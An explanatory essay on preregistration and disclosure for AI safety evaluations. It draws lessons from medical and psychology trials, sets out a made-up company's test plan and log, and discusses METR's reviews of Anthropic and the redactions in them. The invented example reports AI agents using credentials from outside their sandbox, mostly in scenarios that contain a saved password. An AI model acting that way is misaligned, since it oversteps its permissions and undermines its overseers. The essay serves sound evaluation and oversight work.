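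Too many false alarms are dangerous because staff may stop taking them seriously. A company that monitors 40 kinds of behaviour, each with a 20% limit on false alarms, could get eight false alarms when nothing has changed. A low threshold therefore works best when it triggers a cheap second check. E-values make this easy because the evaluator can multiply the first result by one from new data, so an alarm at 5 and a follow-up at 4 give 20. Richter and colleagues suggest using their test similarly, as a screen to decide where a full evaluation is worth the money.

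Medical trials also stop early for futility, when a significant result has become unlikely. Ciolino and colleagues describe a trial of blood sugar control after a stroke that stopped for this reason after enrolling 1,151 of 1,400 planned patients. Stopping for futility can't add false positives, but it can miss real effects. That is often acceptable in a drug trial, but evaluators who stop looking for dangerous behaviour because they haven't found any yet risk missing a dangerous model, which is a more serious mistake than a false positive.

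Zhou and colleagues prove a related limit on passing a system early. In their audits, the tester sets a budget, such as 200 cases, within which she expects to find a weakness if there is one. She can announce a failure at any time. But before the budget runs out, no valid test can pass a sound system more often than the test's permitted error rate, because a tester who has found nothing so far may still find something later. A pass means only that this tester's method did not find a weakness. In the paper's simulations, testers who followed a fixed plan often missed the planted fault and passed the system.

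## What should be fixed and disclosed before the results are known?

The error limits of a sequential test hold only if the evaluator follows her original plan. Readers can check this only if she published the plan before the results came in, a practice called preregistration. Medicine has the longest experience with it, mainly through ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register created by a 1997 US law.

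### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, two (8%) did. All of the later teams had registered their main outcome in advance, while none of the earlier teams had.

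Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference that large (p = 0.0005), but registration may not be the cause, because anything else that changed around 2000 could also have contributed. Kaplan and Irvin found that the two groups used placebos about equally often, so tougher comparisons were not the cause. They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, which would make it harder for any new treatment to show a benefit. The institute had also become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin therefore make no causal claim.

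The later trials contain better evidence. Twelve of the 25 reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the main one. If the 25 teams had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, 12 to 14 of them (48–56%) could have reported success, close to the 57% of the earlier period. Some of these benefits may be real, but a trial that measures 12 unrelated outcomes has a 26% chance of at least one significant benefit even if the treatment does nothing.

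*Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials, or 28%, significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome, so the 8% is not the normal success rate for large trials either.

### Registered reports in psychology

Some psychology journals offer a stricter format, the registered report, in which reviewers judge the plan and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers. The results supported it in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

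The 96% is hard to believe by itself, because even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers were true, the studies would need a 96% chance of detecting each effect. We would see 44% if half the hypotheses were true, the studies detected 83% of the real effects, and 5% of the false hypotheses were supported by chance.

This comparison has a different weakness from the one between heart trials, because researchers choose whether to write a registered report and may do so for ideas they doubt. The format also combines a fixed plan with a promise to publish, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes. Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible that less publication bias, fewer inflated error rates, or both explain part of the difference.

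### Registration without enforcement

A public plan does little if nobody compares it with the final paper. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that called for a correction. The trial teams had correctly reported 76% of their planned main outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and had added 365 new outcomes without saying so.

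All five journals had endorsed a guideline that forbids this. Goldacre and colleagues sent them 58 correction letters, and the journals published 23. Two journals rejected every letter, and one of these said it used its own judgement to decide which outcomes to report.

The project did not examine why the teams switched outcomes, so it does not show that they did it to get better results. It counted an openly declared change as correct reporting, since there are often good reasons to change a plan. The register made the undeclared changes visible, but checking each trial took one to seven hours, and only 29 of the 67 trials had a full public protocol.

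### A record for AI trend claims

A medical team can register its analysis plan before it has any data, but someone studying an AI trend usually has most of the data already. Her plan can protect only the results still to come, so she should list the ones she has seen. The example below is for an invented company that releases an AI agent every quarter and wants to report whether its agents are getting safer.

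| Item | Plan published on 4 January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Measure and version | Share of runs in which the agent uses files or credentials from outside its sandbox; test version 2.1, prompt version 5 |
| Models included | Every agent offered to customers or to most staff, at default settings |
| Start date and reason | March 2026, when the company released its first agent |
| Results already known | 9.4%, 4.3%, 7.0% and 5.8% for the March, June, September and December 2026 agents |
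| Breakpoint rule | No break in the main result; any bend noticed later counts as exploratory |
| Number of runs | 1,000 scenarios, three runs each |
| Stopping rule | Finish all 3,000 runs; a sequential alarm delays the release but does not end the test |
| Comparison models | The latest agent (December) and the best so far (June), both retested alongside the new one |
| What counts as a change | A difference whose 95% interval excludes zero |
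| Publication schedule | Within 30 days of each release, whatever the result |

The company also keeps a log of every run and every change to the plan. A condensed version might look like this.

| Date | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Testing starts on all three agents. |
| 2 March | A server fault cuts off 240 of the new agent's runs. Nobody has seen any scores. Amendment 1: repeat all 240 and keep the partial transcripts. |
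| 5 March | Planned result: 4.1% for the new agent, 6.2% for December, 3.9% for June. |
| 9 March | Exploratory result: 90 of the new agent's 123 failures came from the 100 scenarios that contain a saved password. |
| 20 March | The company publishes the results and the log. |

The company can report that the new agent left its sandbox 2.1 percentage points less often than the previous one (95% interval 0.2 to 4.0). It must also report that the new agent did no better than the June one, with an interval from 1.5 points better to 1.9 points worse. Both intervals cautiously treat the three runs of a scenario as a single observation. Without the plan, the company could have compared the new agent only with the March 2026 failure rate of 9.4% and announced that failures had more than halved.

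The log lets readers account for every run. The company started 3,240 runs of the new agent, counted 3,000, and gave a reason for excluding each of the other 240. If the company had run the whole test twice, the log should show 6,000. A dishonest company could leave runs out, so an outside evaluator should compare the log with the server's usage records.

Publishing the scenarios in advance would let developers train for them. The company can instead publish a hash of the full plan, which is a short code calculated from the file. Any change to the file changes the code, so when the company later releases the file, readers can recalculate the code to check that the plan is the original. But a company could publish hashes of 20 plans and reveal only the one that suited the results. To prevent this, it should number its plans and commit to revealing all of them by a stated date.

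### What developers publish now

Current standards mostly concern the report written after a test. STREAM, a standard proposed in 2025 for chemical and biological evaluations, covers what a test measures, how the developer ran it and how the results informed decisions. But a developer can describe one test fully without mentioning the others it ran.

Legal duties in 2026 also cover much less than the record above. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new frontier model. It also bans materially misleading statements about those risks. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised methods and to document adversarial testing. Neither law requires developers to publish a plan before testing or to list every run.

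Developers' system cards vary in what they disclose. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, gave slope ratios for three breakpoints but not the results of its walk-forward check. Outside reviews add some assurance, though they often depend on what the developer supplies. METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, though METR also had 10 business days to run its own tests. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. About 11 of 212 benchmarks would show a significant change by chance alone, so it matters who decides which scores to discuss, and when.

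Access to the underlying answers can reveal errors that a summary does not show. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including that survey.

Anthropic has also proposed regular public measures of what happens inside AI companies. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July.

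One week is a very short reporting window. If a single safety experiment used 3% of that week's computing power, running it a week later would have lowered Anthropic's figure from 6% to 3%. The 6% is a useful first data point, but it can become part of a trend only if Anthropic measures later weeks in the same way. A record would fix those weeks in advance. It would also fix what counts as safety work, which is hard to define because much research makes models both safer and more capable.

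### What METR could not publish

Anthropic said it planned to have outside evaluators monitor measures like these. METR's assessment this autumn, which produced the estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, shows what outside access can achieve and what its limits are.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the assessment, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. According to METR, Anthropic said it withheld most of the key evidence to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a similar reason for not publishing information about computing power and training, and presents deep access for evaluators as the alternative.

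That reason is plausible, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgment. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that the withheld material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Full publication might not have settled the matter, because METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

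Redaction can also create a selection problem. Suppose an assessment produces 20 pieces of evidence, ten pointing to a faster pace and ten to a slower one. If the company withholds eight of the ten that point to a faster pace, readers see two against ten. There is no sign that Anthropic chose its redactions this way, and METR drew its conclusions from everything it saw. But readers of a redacted report can't rule out this kind of selection. The company and the evaluator could reduce the problem by agreeing before the work starts which kinds of information the company may withhold. The evaluator could also state whether the hidden evidence points to a higher or lower figure than the public evidence does.

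Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, and that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic therefore can't have been reacting to a METR finding, but it did have its own figures, so the timing doesn't establish why it dropped the check. Because METR disclosed the change, readers at least know that the 6% remains Anthropic's own estimate. In a preregistered plan, the check would stay listed as unfinished, with the date and reason it was dropped.

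Better data on computing power would also help to explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if research compute stays constant, but only twice as much if compute grows as fast as labour. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its research compute as AI made its staff more productive, and that allowing for this cuts the share of the acceleration due to AI from METR's 80% to less than half. The dropped check would not have settled this question, because it concerned the split between capabilities and safety, but outsiders need similar figures to test Tadepalli's argument.

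Evaluators also have their own reasons for caution. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Terms also differ between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether, although it made no redactions. If such terms were fixed and published before the work began, readers would know what a missing report might mean.

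### Plans that go out of date

A plan written in January may be a poor fit for the models released by December. METR had good reason to change its time horizon suite this year, when it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones (*METR Time Horizons*). An evaluator who had promised never to change the old suite would have had to keep using tasks she knew were flawed. There may also be no good method to commit to. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled ways to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

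The usual way to handle a change of plan is a dated amendment that states the change, the reason for it and the results its author had already seen. The last item matters most, because removing a broken task can favour a new model only if the evaluator has already seen that model's score. When the change comes late, the evaluator can report the result with and without the task. METR similarly kept both the original and updated versions of its review of the February risk report public and listed the differences. Goldacre and colleagues declared two outcomes that they had added to their own study at the end.

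If a developer amends its plan after every disappointing result, the plan does not bind it, even if the developer discloses every amendment. Readers should treat any result that depends on a late amendment as exploratory, whatever the developer calls it.

A stronger objection is that unplanned work finds many of the real problems. Anthropic found the fourth of its cybersecurity incidents while gathering material for METR, and no list of planned tests would have covered it. Preregistration allows such work but requires a separate label for it. In the invented log, the new agent failed in 30% of the runs with a saved password and in 1.2% of the others. The company should fix that fault without waiting for a planned test to confirm it.

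The "exploratory" label matters when the company later reports progress. Part of the high failure rate in the password scenarios may have been luck, so the rate would probably fall somewhat on a second test even without a fix. To measure the improvement fairly, the company should write new password scenarios, name them in its next plan and run both the old agent and the new one on them. It should also publish exploratory findings on the same schedule as planned ones, so that it can't use the label to withhold bad news.
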